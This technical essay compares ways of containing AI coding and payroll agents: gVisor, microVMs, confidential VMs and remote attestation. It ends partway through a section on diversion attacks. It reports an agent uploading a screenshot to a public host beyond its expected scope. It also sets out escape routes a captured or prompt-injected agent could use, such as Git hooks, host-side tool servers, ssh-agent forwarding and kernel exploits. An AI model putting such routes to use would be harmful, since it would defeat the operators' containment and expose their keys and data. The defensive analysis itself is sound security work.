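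gVisor lies between a container and a virtual machine. As in a virtual machine, the agent has a kernel to itself. But the Sentry has no virtual hardware to manage, takes memory from the host only as it needs it, and remains a process that the host's kernel serves. gVisor's developers call virtual machines "the gold standard" of isolation, yet they also warn against assuming that virtualization hardware makes a system safer. The host software that imitates a device for a virtual machine can be more complicated than a system call, and a flaw in it is just as dangerous. gVisor does not stop side channels in the processor, and it relies on the host's control groups to prevent a program from using up the machine.

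gVisor's isolation reduces speed and compatibility. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young et al., 2019) found that simple system calls were 2.2 times slower under gVisor than in an ordinary container, and that opening a file was 216 times slower. The slowdown in opening files is alarming for a coding agent, since compiling a program can involve opening thousands of them. However, that measurement is old, and an optional setting called directfs now lets the Sentry open files without going through the Gofer, in exchange for a weaker restriction on the Sentry.

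More recently, Tan, Liu and Chen (2026) reported in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* that the company runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents by trial and error. They compared gVisor with ordinary containers more than 74,000 times on code execution and testing. Compatibility problems affected about 1.7% of the test cases, according to gVisor's summary, and Tencent's engineers resolved them. A small firm without the resources to investigate each failure might be left with some tests that do not run.

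### Three agents in one chat room

*Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (Perot and Chen, 2026), published in April by two gVisor developers, describes a design for running several agents on one machine. Three open-source agents, OpenClaw, PicoClaw and Hermes Agent, each run in their own gVisor sandbox. A fourth sandbox holds the server that runs the agents' language models, so no prompt has to leave the machine.

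Hermes Agent is divided further, with the code it generates running in one sandbox, its web browser in another, and its search service in several more. Perot and Chen did not fully trust the browser project, so they also compiled the browser inside a temporary sandbox. If a hostile web page took over the browser, the attacker would still have to escape the browser's sandbox and break into the agent's.

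Each agent has an account on a server for Matrix, an open-source messaging system, and chats with the other agents and their human user in one room. The server runs in a separate sandbox. The agents can work together without access to each other's files or memory, but a compromised agent could still send the others a prompt injection, because their models read its messages. All three agents also send their prompts to the same model server. To keep the demonstration simple, Perot and Chen turned off some of the authentication and let one agent accept messages from anyone, and they tell readers not to do this in real use.

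During the demonstration, OpenClaw took a screenshot of a web page but could not display it in its own interface, so it uploaded the image to a public hosting service and replied with the address. This did no harm because the screenshot showed gVisor's public website. Uploading a screenshot of a private e-mail would have leaked it through a network connection that the sandbox allowed, without any sandbox escape. Perot and Chen call gVisor "necessary, but not sufficient" because it does not determine what an agent should have access to. "Necessary" is too strong, since a virtual machine can also separate an agent from the host's kernel.

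They also concede that the design is contrived and recommend a simpler one for practical use. The agent's main program runs in a sandbox, where it can repair and update itself and the operator can undo any damage. The policy engine and the credentials stay outside, so the agent can use a password but can't read it or change the rules for its use. Tools that don't need local files get their own sandboxes, which keep them from reading the host's files. Without one, a video conversion tool might copy the host's passwords into its output if an attacker gave it a video file that names a password file as its subtitles. A simple database for the agent's memory doesn't need a sandbox if it has no network access and doesn't need to run code.

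Perot and Chen say gVisor sandboxes start and stop in milliseconds, which is fast enough to create one for each tool call, although they give no exact figure. But gVisor is still hard to build into existing agents, and their demonstration does not give each of Hermes Agent's tool calls a separate sandbox.

### Can a shared kernel hold hostile code?

The argument against shared kernels is that Linux is so large that it has exploitable faults, and an agent that can run any program can reach them. One such fault is enough to take over the host, so a shared kernel cannot contain hostile code.

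Linux has tens of millions of lines of source code, although much of this consists of drivers and other parts that a given server never loads. seL4 is much smaller because it is a microkernel, which does little more than keep programs' memory separate, schedule the programs and pass messages between them. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a mathematical proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C do exactly what their specification requires. If the hardware also works as specified, this rules out many of the faults that attackers exploit in Linux, but it does not rule out leaks through timing.

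On seL4, the test script would have to request the key from a separate file-server program. The kernel delivers a message only if the sender holds a capability, an unforgeable token that grants the right to send it, so a script without one could not make the request. But seL4 alone does not run Linux programs, and the coding agent needs compilers, package managers and test tools written for Linux. The firm could run Linux in a virtual machine on top of seL4, but the agent would then have a separate kernel. seL4 is therefore a counterexample to the general claim that no shared kernel can contain hostile code, but it does not give the firm a shared kernel that can run its coding agent.

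There is now very strong evidence that Linux has exploitable flaws. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents built working exploits for 948 distinct kernel flaws, each giving an ordinary user root access. The search cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 per flaw. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it also patched the flaws, and that people were already discussing a third of them in public. A patch protects only the servers that install it, and the low price suggests that others could afford a similar search.

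In *Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01*, Sultan (2026) examined all 481 kernel flaws added to the public catalogue since 1 July and judged that none generally called for an emergency patch, though a few were urgent for particular systems. This suggests that raw counts exaggerate the danger to an ordinary server, but a server that runs unread code every day is more exposed than most. OpenAI's result also weakens the argument that counts exaggerate the danger, because a working exploit shows that an attacker could use the flaw. Giving the agent a separate kernel does not guarantee safety either, because one of Sultan's urgent cases let a virtual machine take over its host.

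The best reply is that an attacker in a sandbox can exploit a kernel flaw only through the system calls that the sandbox allows, and a narrower filter allows fewer calls. Two flaws from 2026 show how much this helps.

The University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) describes a flaw that dates from 2017 and affects most versions of Linux. An ordinary user could change four bytes at a time in the kernel's in-memory copy of any file they could read. A Landlock rule that made `/usr` read-only would not have stopped the attack, which required only read access to the file. The attack also required the kernel's cryptography interface, which few programs use. Docker's filter now blocks that interface, and a firm that had blocked it earlier would have been safe from this attack before anyone knew of the flaw.

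GhostLock is harder to filter out. *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the exploit gives an ordinary user root access in about five seconds, succeeds 97% of the time, and makes container escapes possible. The flaw is in the futex, the mechanism programs use to coordinate their threads. A filter can refuse particular futex operations, because the operation is a plain number in the call's arguments, but refusing them all would break most multithreaded programs. gVisor's Sentry also uses futexes on the host, but the test script cannot choose the arguments of those host calls, so it would have to take over the Sentry before trying the exploit.

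Narrow system-call filters work best for programs with specific jobs. A video converter needs few system calls, and its developer can list them. gVisor's developers point out that a general-purpose filter has to allow most of the kernel's interface, and the coding agent is about as general-purpose as a program can be. It installs software nobody chose in advance and runs tests nobody has read. The argument against a shared kernel succeeds for this agent in an ordinary container, in the sense that its safety depends on no attacker finding a reachable kernel flaw before the firm installs the patch. The argument is much weaker for a tool with a short list of permitted calls.

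### The boundary for the coding agent

An ordinary container is inadequate under the coding agent's threat model, which does not treat the kernel as trusted. It would be adequate if the firm feared only mistakes, such as a script that deletes the wrong directory, because a confused agent does not look for kernel exploits.

If the firm keeps its current threat model, it needs a microVM (a small virtual machine with its own kernel) where the server supports one, and at least gVisor otherwise. A rented server is often already a virtual machine, and some hosting companies do not let customers run other virtual machines inside it. The Kubernetes project's Agent Sandbox recommends gVisor for such cases because gVisor needs no hardware virtualization. The firm should test its compilers and test suites under gVisor first, since failures are most likely in software that uses unusual kernel features.

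The shared-kernel mechanisms are still useful around the stronger boundary. The firm can give the agent access only to `/work/project`, cap its memory with a control group, and keep the administrators' keys and the model provider's credentials outside the sandbox. The proxy can allow downloads from the package registry and block uploads to it, but only if it can read the requests. If the traffic is encrypted, the proxy must decrypt each request before passing it on, so the firm must also trust the proxy.

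## Isolation with a separate kernel

A virtual machine gives the coding agent its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel does not yet control the rented server. The Linux system inside the virtual machine is called the guest, and its kernel is the guest kernel.

On a Linux server, KVM and a virtual machine monitor divide the hypervisor's work. KVM, part of the host's kernel, uses the processor's virtualization features to run the guest. The virtual machine monitor, an ordinary program on the host, sets up the guest's memory and emulates its disk, network card and other devices.

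### How a processor runs a second kernel

Processors that support virtualization have a separate guest mode. The monitor starts the coding agent's virtual machine through KVM, which switches the processor into guest mode. The guest kernel then runs directly on the processor and has a kernel's usual control over the programs inside the virtual machine.

When the test script tries to open `/home/admin/.ssh/id_ed25519`, the guest kernel handles the system call without involving the host kernel. It looks in its own file system, finds no such file and returns an error.

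Suppose the script then takes over the guest kernel and looks for the key in the server's memory instead. A kernel keeps page tables, which translate the addresses that programs use into physical addresses. In a virtual machine, the guest's tables produce only an intermediate address, which the processor translates again using tables that KVM controls. KVM's tables cover only the memory that the host has given this virtual machine. The script can write any address into the guest's tables, but none will lead to the host's memory or the payroll agent's. The host can still read the guest's memory unless the guest is a confidential virtual machine.

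Translating each address twice takes longer. With the usual four levels of tables, an ordinary translation needs up to four reads from memory. In a virtual machine, each of the guest's four tables is at an intermediate address, so the processor needs four reads to find the table and one to read it. That makes 20 reads, and translating the final address takes four more, for 24 in total. Processors store recent translations, so most memory accesses avoid this work. Hosts also reduce the work by managing memory in 2-megabyte pages instead of the usual 4 kilobytes.

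Some guest operations require the host. If the guest uses memory that KVM's tables don't yet cover, or runs an instruction that KVM intercepts, the processor leaves guest mode and passes control to KVM, which is called a VM exit. KVM handles some exits itself, for example by supplying more memory, and passes others to the monitor. The guest then continues where it stopped.

Virtual devices depend on these exits. When the coding agent compiles a program, the guest kernel reads source files from a virtual disk. It writes a request into memory that the monitor can also read, specifying which part of the disk to read and where to put the data. It then notifies the monitor, usually by causing an exit. The monitor checks the request, reads the data from an ordinary file on the host and places it in the guest's memory. The guest controls everything in the request, so if the monitor fails to check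 a length or an address, a hostile guest may be able to overwrite the monitor's memory.

### Firecracker

A traditional monitor imitates a whole computer, including hardware that few guests use. In 2015, a security researcher found that a guest could attack QEMU, a monitor widely used with KVM, through its imitation of a floppy disk controller. A microVM leaves out most of these devices.

Amazon Web Services developed Firecracker, the best-known microVM monitor, for Lambda, a service that runs customers' short programs on demand. Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) explains that Lambda first used traditional virtual machines, which could not start and scale quickly enough to support the features customers wanted. Amazon released Firecracker as open source in November 2018, and its engineers described the design in a conference paper, *Firecracker* (Agache,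 Brooker and colleagues, 2020).

Firecracker uses KVM but replaces QEMU with a small monitor written in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. The original design gave the guest little more than a disk, a network card, a text console and a direct connection to the host. It also loaded the Linux kernel directly, without imitating the firmware that starts an ordinary computer. According to Lin (2026), in *Paper Notes*, the Firecracker paper reports about 3 megabytes of extra memory per microVM and a start-up time of about 125 milliseconds. These figures come from Firecracker's own developers and are six years old, but they show why it was practical for a provider to give every customer's program a separate kernel.

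Providers now do the same for agents. *Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) lists Amazon's AgentCore and E2B among the agent platforms that use microVMs. Docker's hosted sandboxes for coding agents also use them, according to InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026).

*Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), from the security company Kudelski Security, compares four products with quite different isolation boundaries. Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox use microVMs, nono uses Landlock or Seatbelt, and OpenShell adds Landlock and seccomp to a container.

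### What an attacker has to break

An attacker inside a microVM first needs control of the guest kernel, which may take no effort. Docker, for example, lets the agent act as administrator inside its virtual machine and relies on the hypervisor to contain it.

The attacker can then target KVM or the monitor. A serious flaw in KVM can give control of the host's kernel immediately, because KVM is part of it. A flaw in the monitor gives control of one ordinary process on the host. If seccomp and other restrictions confine that process, the attacker needs a second flaw, in the host's kernel, and must exploit it through the few system calls that the monitor is allowed to make.

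Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, measured how much contact five sandbox products had with the host's kernel. They ran each product with its default settings on the same rented physical server. Each product ran a light task, which printed a short text a hundred times, and a heavy task, which loaded two Python data libraries a hundred times. They counted how many different system calls each sandbox's own software made to the host. They also checked 28 places where a program might learn something about the host, such as its processor model or disk serial numbers.

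| Product | Boundary | Different host system calls (light / heavy task) | Host details leaked (of 28) | Version of the isolation software, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis | MicroVM (Cloud Hypervisor) | 5 / 8 | 1 | Unchanged for 471 days |
| E2B, self-hosted | MicroVM (Firecracker) | 13 / 13 | 0 | Unchanged for 399 days |
| Microsandbox | MicroVM (libkrun) | 22 / 25 | 0 | Updated every one to three months |
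| gVisor | Second kernel running as a program | 33 / 41 | 2 | Current |
| Daytona | Container | 57 / 62 | 10 | Current |

The microVMs made the fewest kinds of system calls, and for Firecracker the number did not change with the task. However, the count does not capture all of the exposure, because KVM handles many VM exits inside the host's kernel without any further system call. Daytona also does not represent containers well, because it runs them in a privileged mode that turns off Docker's seccomp filter.

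The record of published flaws is less favorable to microVMs. In the two years to May 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov found two flaws in Firecracker and one in Cloud Hypervisor that could help an attacker cross into the host. All three became public in 2026. One Firecracker flaw let a guest write outside the bounds of the monitor's memory. It was in the code for PCI, a standard way of connecting devices that Firecracker's original design left out. The other was in the program that confines the monitor, and it let an attacker overwrite files on the host. Neither was shown to let an attacker take over the host. The Cloud Hypervisor flaw was in its virtual disk, and the official advisory warned that an attacker could develop it into a full escape.

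Over the same period, the software behind ordinary containers had four escape flaws and gVisor had none. Libkrun had no published flaws of any kind, but the researchers don't treat this as evidence that it is secure, because they found no sign that its developers fuzz it, or test it with large numbers of unexpected inputs. gVisor's lack of escape flaws is better evidence because an automated system fuzzes it continuously and publishes the results.

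Slow updates can matter more than the choice of boundary. Cloud Hypervisor's developers released a fix on the day they announced the virtual disk flaw, but Arrakis still installed a version from early 2025. E2B's self-hosted edition had gone at least 44 days without the fix for Firecracker's memory flaw. Daytona, which has the weakest boundary of the five, already included the published fixes for its container software. For the firm, a microVM product that never updates its monitor could be a worse choice than an up-to-date gVisor.

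### The memory an idle agent holds

Firecracker's 3 megabytes cover only the monitor's overhead. The guest's memory takes up far more, and agents use it unevenly. While the coding agent waits for a reply from its model, its harness does almost nothing. If the model then requests a test that needs two gigabytes, the guest uses that much until the test ends.

The host supplies this memory as the guest touches it. When the test ends, the guest kernel marks the memory as free, but the host may not get it back. Wu and colleagues explain that Linux can report free memory to the host, but the guest kernel tends to scatter a tool's data among the harness's data. A 2-megabyte page may therefore contain both, and the host cannot reclaim the whole page without disturbing the harness. The host could reduce the virtual machine's memory limit instead, but nobody knows how much the next tool will need.

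The Tide system manages memory using information the harness has about its own work. It places the harness in one region of memory and each substantial tool run in another, and no two regions share a 2-megabyte page. When a tool finishes, Tide has the host discard that tool's region. During a long wait for the model, it has the host move the harness's region to disk. A small program called Anchor keeps running to receive the model's reply, and the host brings the harness back into memory when needed.

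Wu and colleagues tested Tide on one server with 256 gigabytes of memory. They replayed recorded runs of six tasks, such as recovering a log and merging tables, with each of three coding harnesses. Compared with ordinary Firecracker, Tide reduced memory use over time by 45% for OpenCode, 41% for OpenClaude and 34% for Codex, and made the runs 5%, 1% and 2% longer respectively. These percentages exclude the memory already in use when each replay began, so the percentage reduction for the whole virtual machine would be smaller. The test also used only one recorded run per task and harness, so it shows little about how much the reduction varies.

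Tide matters most to a provider running thousands of agents. With three agents on its server, the firm could probably buy more memory instead. Tide requires a modified guest kernel and a new channel through which the guest sends memory addresses to the monitor. An attacker who controls the guest can send false addresses, so the monitor has to check them as carefully as it checks a disk request.

### SideKernel and the use of sandboxes

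A programmer can also run an agent in a microVM on a laptop. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes such a sandbox for Claude Code on Apple computers. Its threat model treats the agent as the adversary and assumes it has full control inside the virtual machine, whether because of a prompt injection or its own mistake. The sandbox should protect the laptop's running programs and unshared files, and stop the agent from sending shared data elsewhere or attacking other machines.

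SideKernel's monitor uses Apple's virtualization software to run a small Linux guest. The guest automatically gets access to the folder where the user starts the agent, and the agent can change anything in it. A proxy on the laptop adds the user's Claude credentials to outgoing requests, so the credentials stay outside the guest except during the first login. One command blocks all network access except to Anthropic's model service, and only the user can approve reconnecting. SideKernel has no setting for permitting individual sites.

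Prasakis chose these features after asking 80 people about their use of coding agents. Of the 68 who used them, 26 (38%) were running them in a sandbox, 7 had stopped doing so and 35 had never done so. Of those 35, 21 said they had never considered it. The 33 current and former sandbox users complained most often about network connections, setting up their tools again and sharing files.

The survey is weak evidence about coding-agent users in general. Prasakis recruited people through his professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich and his university, and a third of the agent users worked in security. He therefore expects sandboxes to be rarer among ordinary users. However, the survey's wording may have undercounted sandbox use. Seven of the people who said they had never used a sandbox also said their agent's built-in sandboxing was sufficient, so some of them may well have been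 running one. Even a random sample of this size would leave a range of roughly 28% to 50%. The survey does show that many technically skilled people run coding agents without setting up separate isolation.

Prasakis evaluated SideKernel by checking whether it and four other microVM sandboxes had built-in ways to do 23 things, such as pasting an image into the agent's session or keeping installed packages after a restart. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19 checks, and Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM each passed 12. Prasakis wrote both the tests and the software. Most of the checks concern convenience, and none measures speed or resistance to attack. SideKernel has not had a formal security review either, so its claim to security rests on the general strength of microVMs.

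Some convenient features also weaken the boundary. SideKernel automatically makes any network port the agent opens available on the laptop, and Prasakis acknowledges that a malicious agent could use this to offer a harmful service to the user's other programs.

### Shared folders, tool servers and graphics cards

A coding agent with no outside connection would be of little use, so every practical sandbox has openings. Docker's *Isolation layers* lists many of the openings in Docker Sandboxes.

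The project folder is usually the most important gap in the isolation. By default, Docker's command for starting an agent shares the current folder and lets the agent change it. Suppose the test script cannot escape from the virtual machine but adds a Git hook, a program that Git runs automatically at certain moments, to `/work/project`. When an administrator next commits a change outside the sandbox, the hook runs with the administrator's permissions and can read the private key. Git's diffs do not normally show hooks, so the administrator may approve the visible code and still run the attack. Build scripts and editor settings can be used in a similar way.

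Hard links are a less obvious problem. A hard link is a second name for the same file, possibly in another folder. Docker checks the name the agent uses to reach a file, so an agent that changes a hard-linked file in the project also changes it everywhere else it is linked. Some package managers use hard links to save disk space, so an agent that altered a library in one project could also alter it in others.

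Docker's clone mode keeps the agent's changes to the project from reaching the host by these routes until someone fetches them. The agent gets a read-only view of the original project and works on its own copy inside the virtual machine. The read-only view still includes files that Git ignores, which often hold passwords. If the firm left the payroll database's password in such a file, the coding agent could read it.

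Tool servers can bypass the hypervisor. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting a model to external tools. When a user registers a local tool server through Docker's gateway for this protocol, the server runs on the host, outside the virtual machine. Suppose the firm adds a tool that converts documents and accepts any file name. A captured coding agent could use it to convert the administrator's private key. The hypervisor would not stop this, since the tool would be reading a host file with its ordinary permissions.

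Docker also forwards the user's ssh-agent by default. This program holds private keys and uses them on request to log in to other machines. The test script can't copy a key from ssh-agent, but it can log in through ssh-agent to any server that accepts the key and that the network rules allow. For the firm, this could be nearly as harmful as a stolen key, although the access ends when the sandbox stops.

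A separate kernel does not limit where the agent can send data either. In *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes*, Geiger (2026) notes that Red Hat's virtual-machine sandbox contains kernel exploits but does not filter network traffic. He recommends combining it with OpenShell, whose proxy restricts that traffic. Docker Sandboxes already sends the agent's ordinary web traffic through a host proxy that enforces network rules.

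If the coding agent has to test machine-learning programs, the firm might give its virtual machine direct control of a physical graphics card, which is known as passthrough. The card can read and write the server's memory without using the processor's page tables, so the host must set up another piece of hardware, the IOMMU, to restrict the card to the guest's memory. If the IOMMU is missing or badly configured, a hostile guest can use the card to read the host's memory.

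Even with a correct IOMMU, the guest can send commands straight to the card's firmware. The firm must then trust that firmware and clear the card before another agent uses it, since data or altered settings may remain. Passthrough also usually requires the host to keep all of the guest's memory in place, because the card might access any part of it at any time. This would rule out most of Tide's savings.

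### The same boundary against a more capable agent

*Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) reports a 2026 test in which an off-the-shelf virtual machine was not enough to contain a model skilled at cyberattacks. How well an isolation tier contains an agent therefore depends partly on the agent's ability.

A microVM should stop a captured agent that can only run published exploits, as long as the firm installs updates promptly. An agent that can find new flaws is a much greater threat, because even an up-to-date monitor has no fix for a flaw its developers don't know about.

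The firm may not notice when its coding agent becomes able to find new flaws. If the agent uses a remote model, the provider can replace that model with a more capable one without changing the harness, the microVM or the server's settings. The threat model's entry for the agent's abilities would then be out of date. The firm should review the boundary whenever the agent's model changes, much as it would after changing the monitor.

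If an agent is skilled in cyberattack, the firm can remove every virtual device and shared folder the work does not need, and use clone mode for the project. The firm should also move the agent to a separate physical server that holds no payroll records or administrators' keys. An agent that escaped the virtual machine would then control that server, but it would still have to attack the firm's other servers over the network.

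## Confidential computing and remote attestation

A microVM, like other sandboxes, protects the host from the program inside it. It keeps the coding agent from reading the rented server's memory, but the server's hypervisor can still read the microVM's memory. The payroll supplier needs the program protected from the host instead. Confidential computing provides this protection by running the program in a trusted execution environment (TEE).

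Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) lists three properties of a TEE. Even the operating system's kernel cannot read the TEE's memory. Debugging features such as breakpoints and traces are off, so nobody can use them to watch or alter the program. The TEE can also produce a signed proof that it is running the expected code.

Hardware has to enforce these properties, because anyone who controls the kernel can disable software-only protections. Cryptographic methods can also compute on data without decrypting it, but Forough and colleagues put the overhead at two to four orders of magnitude, which rules out interactive use of a large language model.

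A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a TEE that encloses a whole virtual machine. It protects the firm from the payroll agent, as an ordinary virtual machine would, and also protects the supplier from the host.

### Memory encryption and page ownership

AMD's technology for CVMs is called SEV-SNP. Suppose the payroll agent runs in one, and an administrator who controls the hypervisor wants the salaries.

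When the CVM starts, the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, creates an encryption key for it. The memory controller encrypts the CVM's private data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it only when that CVM reads it back. The hypervisor has no access to the key, so if the administrator copies this data from memory to a file, the file contains only ciphertext.

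Encryption alone would not stop the administrator from tampering. The hypervisor controls the tables that translate the guest's addresses, so it could swap two of the agent's pages and make one employee's record appear in place of another's. SEV-SNP prevents this with a reverse map table, which records the virtual machine that owns each 4-kilobyte page and the guest address where the page belongs. The processor checks each translation against this table and blocks the access if they disagree. It also blocks the hypervisor from writing to the agent's private pages.

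The hypervisor manages the server's memory, so it may legitimately replace one page with another. It could abuse this by swapping a page of salary data for a blank one. SEV-SNP therefore marks each new page as unvalidated, and the guest kernel must accept it with a special instruction before using it. A correctly written guest accepts each address only once, so a secret replacement causes an error.

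The processor's registers may hold part of a salary record when the guest hands control to the hypervisor. The processor encrypts the saved registers, and the hypervisor receives only the values that the guest explicitly passes to it.

Disk and network requests must still pass through memory that the host can read. The guest marks some pages as shared and copies outgoing data into them. SEV-SNP does not encrypt shared pages, so the software in the CVM must encrypt its files and network traffic first.

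### Other processors and graphics cards

Intel's TDX gives each virtual machine its own memory key too, but relies more on software. The TDX module, a program signed by Intel, runs in a special processor mode and manages the translation tables for private memory. The hypervisor can change these tables only through the module. The payroll supplier would therefore have to trust the module as well as the processor. On Arm processors with the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), protected virtual machines are called realms. A small monitor manages them, and the hardware blocks the hypervisor from accessing their memory.

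Forough and colleagues compare these three platforms with three others.

| Platform | What it protects | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Selected parts of one application, called enclaves | Small components; the narrowest boundary of the six |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | Existing agents, with few changes; more software to trust than in an enclave |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | The same as TDX |
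| Arm TrustZone | A separate "secure world" on the device | Phones and edge devices |
| Arm CCA | A realm | Confidential virtual machines on newer Arm processors |
| NVIDIA H100 | Memory and computation on the graphics card | Running the model itself |

The whole-machine platforms suit the payroll agent because its harness, tools and database can run on them with few changes. An enclave would leave less code to trust, but somebody would first have to separate the parts of the agent that handle salaries from the rest.

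If the supplier also wants to run the language model on the rented server, it will probably need a graphics card. The five processor platforms can use one but don't protect the data in the card's memory. NVIDIA's H100 reserves a protected region of its memory, disables performance-monitoring features that could reveal what it is computing, and produces its own attestation.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to get data into such a card. In the first, the server's main processor passes along the encrypted prompt and model weights (the numbers that determine the model's behavior), and only the card can decrypt them. This suits a service that only runs a model. In the second, a CVM decrypts the data, encrypts it again for the card and sends it over. The payroll agent needs the second method because its harness has to read the model's answers and carry out its tool calls, which means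 handling salaries on the main processor.

A card without these features can instead be attached as an extension of the processor's TEE. It then provides no protection of its own, so security depends on keeping everyone else from reaching the card. Large models often run on several cards, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the security of the links between cards out of their analysis.

Some organizations now use confidential computing in production, but more are still testing it. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the market research company IDC in which 75% of organizations said they were adopting it. Only 18% had it in production, and the other 57% were running pilots or tests.

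### What the host still controls

The host controls when a CVM runs, so the hosting company can suspend the payroll agent on payday. The supplier's threat model excludes denial of service for this reason.

The host also still controls storage. It cannot read a properly encrypted disk, but it can delete the disk or replace it with an older copy, which will decrypt correctly. To detect the replacement, the agent needs a record of the latest version stored where the host cannot alter it. The host controls the network as well, so it can delay, drop or redirect messages, and observe when the agent sends them and how large they are.

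Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a cloud provider's administrative interface can shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a service even when operators cannot log in to it. A provider can restrict this interface too, but customers will find the restrictions hard to check. Amazon had an outside company examine the restrictions in its Nitro system, but a customer who uses Nitro to keep data from Amazon must still trust hardware and software that Amazon made. With SEV-SNP, by contrast, the payroll supplier relies on AMD to protect it from the hosting company, which is a separate business.

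### Attestation of the payroll agent

With only the mechanisms described so far, the supplier cannot tell whether its agent is actually in a CVM. The hosting company could start an ordinary virtual machine and claim that it was confidential. Remote attestation is meant to let the supplier check. *TrustMee* (2026), a paper on checking attestation evidence, describes an attester sending evidence of its state to a remote verifier. Here the payroll agent's CVM is the attester, and a program on the supplier's own computers is the verifier.

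The procedure starts at launch. The host loads the initial software into memory, including the guest's firmware and usually fingerprints of its kernel and settings. The AMD Secure Processor computes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the input changes. In simplified form, it processes the pages one after another:

`dᵢ = H(dᵢ₋₁, H(pageᵢ), addressᵢ)`

Here `H` is the hash function, and the last value of `d` is the launch measurement. Each value depends on the one before, so the host cannot alter, omit or reorder a page without changing the measurement. But the host can read everything it loads, so the supplier must keep the secret prompt out of the initial software and send it later.

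Once running, the agent creates a key pair, keeps the private key in protected memory and gives out the public key. The supplier's verifier sends the agent a fresh random number. The agent hashes the public key and the random number together and asks the Secure Processor for a report that includes the hash. The host cannot reuse an earlier report because its hash was made with a different random number.

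The Secure Processor adds the launch measurement, the firmware version, the chip's identity and the virtual machine's settings to the report and signs it. According to *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), the signing key derives from secrets unique to the chip and from the version of its firmware and other trusted components. AMD publishes certificates for these keys, so the supplier can check that a genuine AMD processor signed the report.

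The supplier then compares the measurement with the one it calculated from its own copy of the software. It should also reject outdated firmware and any virtual machine started with debugging allowed, because SEV-SNP's debugging mode lets the host decrypt memory. Updating the guest kernel changes the expected measurement, so the supplier has to recalculate it before each release.

If everything matches, the supplier uses the public key from the report to set up an encrypted connection, then sends the secret prompt, the disk encryption key and the agent's credentials over it. A key management service can automate this step by releasing a key only to software that presents the right report.

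The measurement covers the whole virtual machine, so a supplier with several agents in one CVM would need another layer of attestation to tell them apart. The research system Omega provides this layer.

The firm, by contrast, needs attestation because it is handing over its employees' bank details and wants to know that the supplier's software won't copy them elsewhere. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the owner of the data be able to audit how it flows through the system, and note that the owner must otherwise trust whoever wrote the software. The firm could inspect the harness's source code, build it and compare its measurement with the attested one. But it can't inspect the prompt, which the supplier sends later to tell the model what to do. So the firm also needs rules in the harness that no prompt can change, such as a fixed list of bank addresses the agent may contact.

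### What a valid report proves

A valid attestation report doesn't establish several of the premises the supplier needs to conclude that the agent can be trusted.

The supplier must assume that the signing key is still secret and the processor is working as designed. These assumptions usually hold against a remote attacker, but *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., 2026) shows that a small device fitted to the server's memory can be used to forge attestation reports on Intel TDX.

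The comparison must also catch substituted software. Contrast, a product from Edgeless Systems, runs containers in CVMs and generates policies that specify which container images may run. Sardar and colleagues list a critical advisory from August 2026 which says that these policies did not detect every substitution. The wrong container could therefore run inside a virtual machine that the processor had measured correctly.

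Software that passes attestation may still be unsafe. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-145606* (2026) describes a critical flaw in Contrast before version 1.26.2, whose virtual machines automatically mounted or activated disk partitions that were neither encrypted nor verified. Because the host supplies the virtual disks, the flaw gave the host a way to influence a machine designed to treat it as untrusted. Attestation would not have exposed the problem, and would even have reassured the customer, because the measured software was the software Edgeless had released.

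A launch measurement also goes out of date. If an attacker exploits a flaw in the payroll agent's harness on Tuesday, a new report on Wednesday will contain the same launch measurement as Monday's. Some systems also record later events, such as each program the kernel starts, but changing data in a running program's memory may not trigger such an event.

The last assumption, about behavior, is the least safe for an agent. Even if attestation works as designed and the harness and model are exactly what the supplier measured, the model may still obey a prompt injection in an employee's expense form. An expert with an ordinary program's code can in principle work out what it will do with a given input, but nobody can do this reliably for a large language model, even with its exact weights. Sardar and colleagues likewise warn that evidence of an agent's technical state does not show that anyone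 can control the agent.

A valid report therefore shows only that a genuine processor started a virtual machine with this software and these settings. This is still very useful to the supplier, because it rules out a host that secretly runs the agent in an ordinary virtual machine or adds a program to copy the prompt. But the supplier must also know that the report came from the machine it is connected to.

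### Diversion and relay attacks

The supplier would normally connect to its agent over TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. In the opening exchange, called the handshake, each side sends a fresh public value, and both sides derive secret keys from the pair. The server also proves its identity with a certificate and a signature. Attested TLS adds an attestation report, which IETF's *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (2026) classifies by whether it comes before, during or after the handshake. (The IETF, the Internet Engineering Task Force, develops internet standards.)

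Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and several colleagues found two attacks on attested TLS and published them in separate papers in 2026. Press coverage has tended to conflate the two attacks.

In a diversion attack, the client reaches the wrong machine. Suppose an attacker has compromised one of a hosting company's hundreds of genuine AMD servers. The attacker starts a copy of the supplier's software there and redirects the supplier's connection to it. The signature and the measurement are valid, so the supplier sends its secrets to the compromised server. A separate IETF draft attributes these attacks to evidence that lacks a unique hardware identifier. The supplier could check the chip's identity in the report, but it would first need a reliable list of the hosting company's chips. Participants in the IETF's discussion have asked where such a list would come from.

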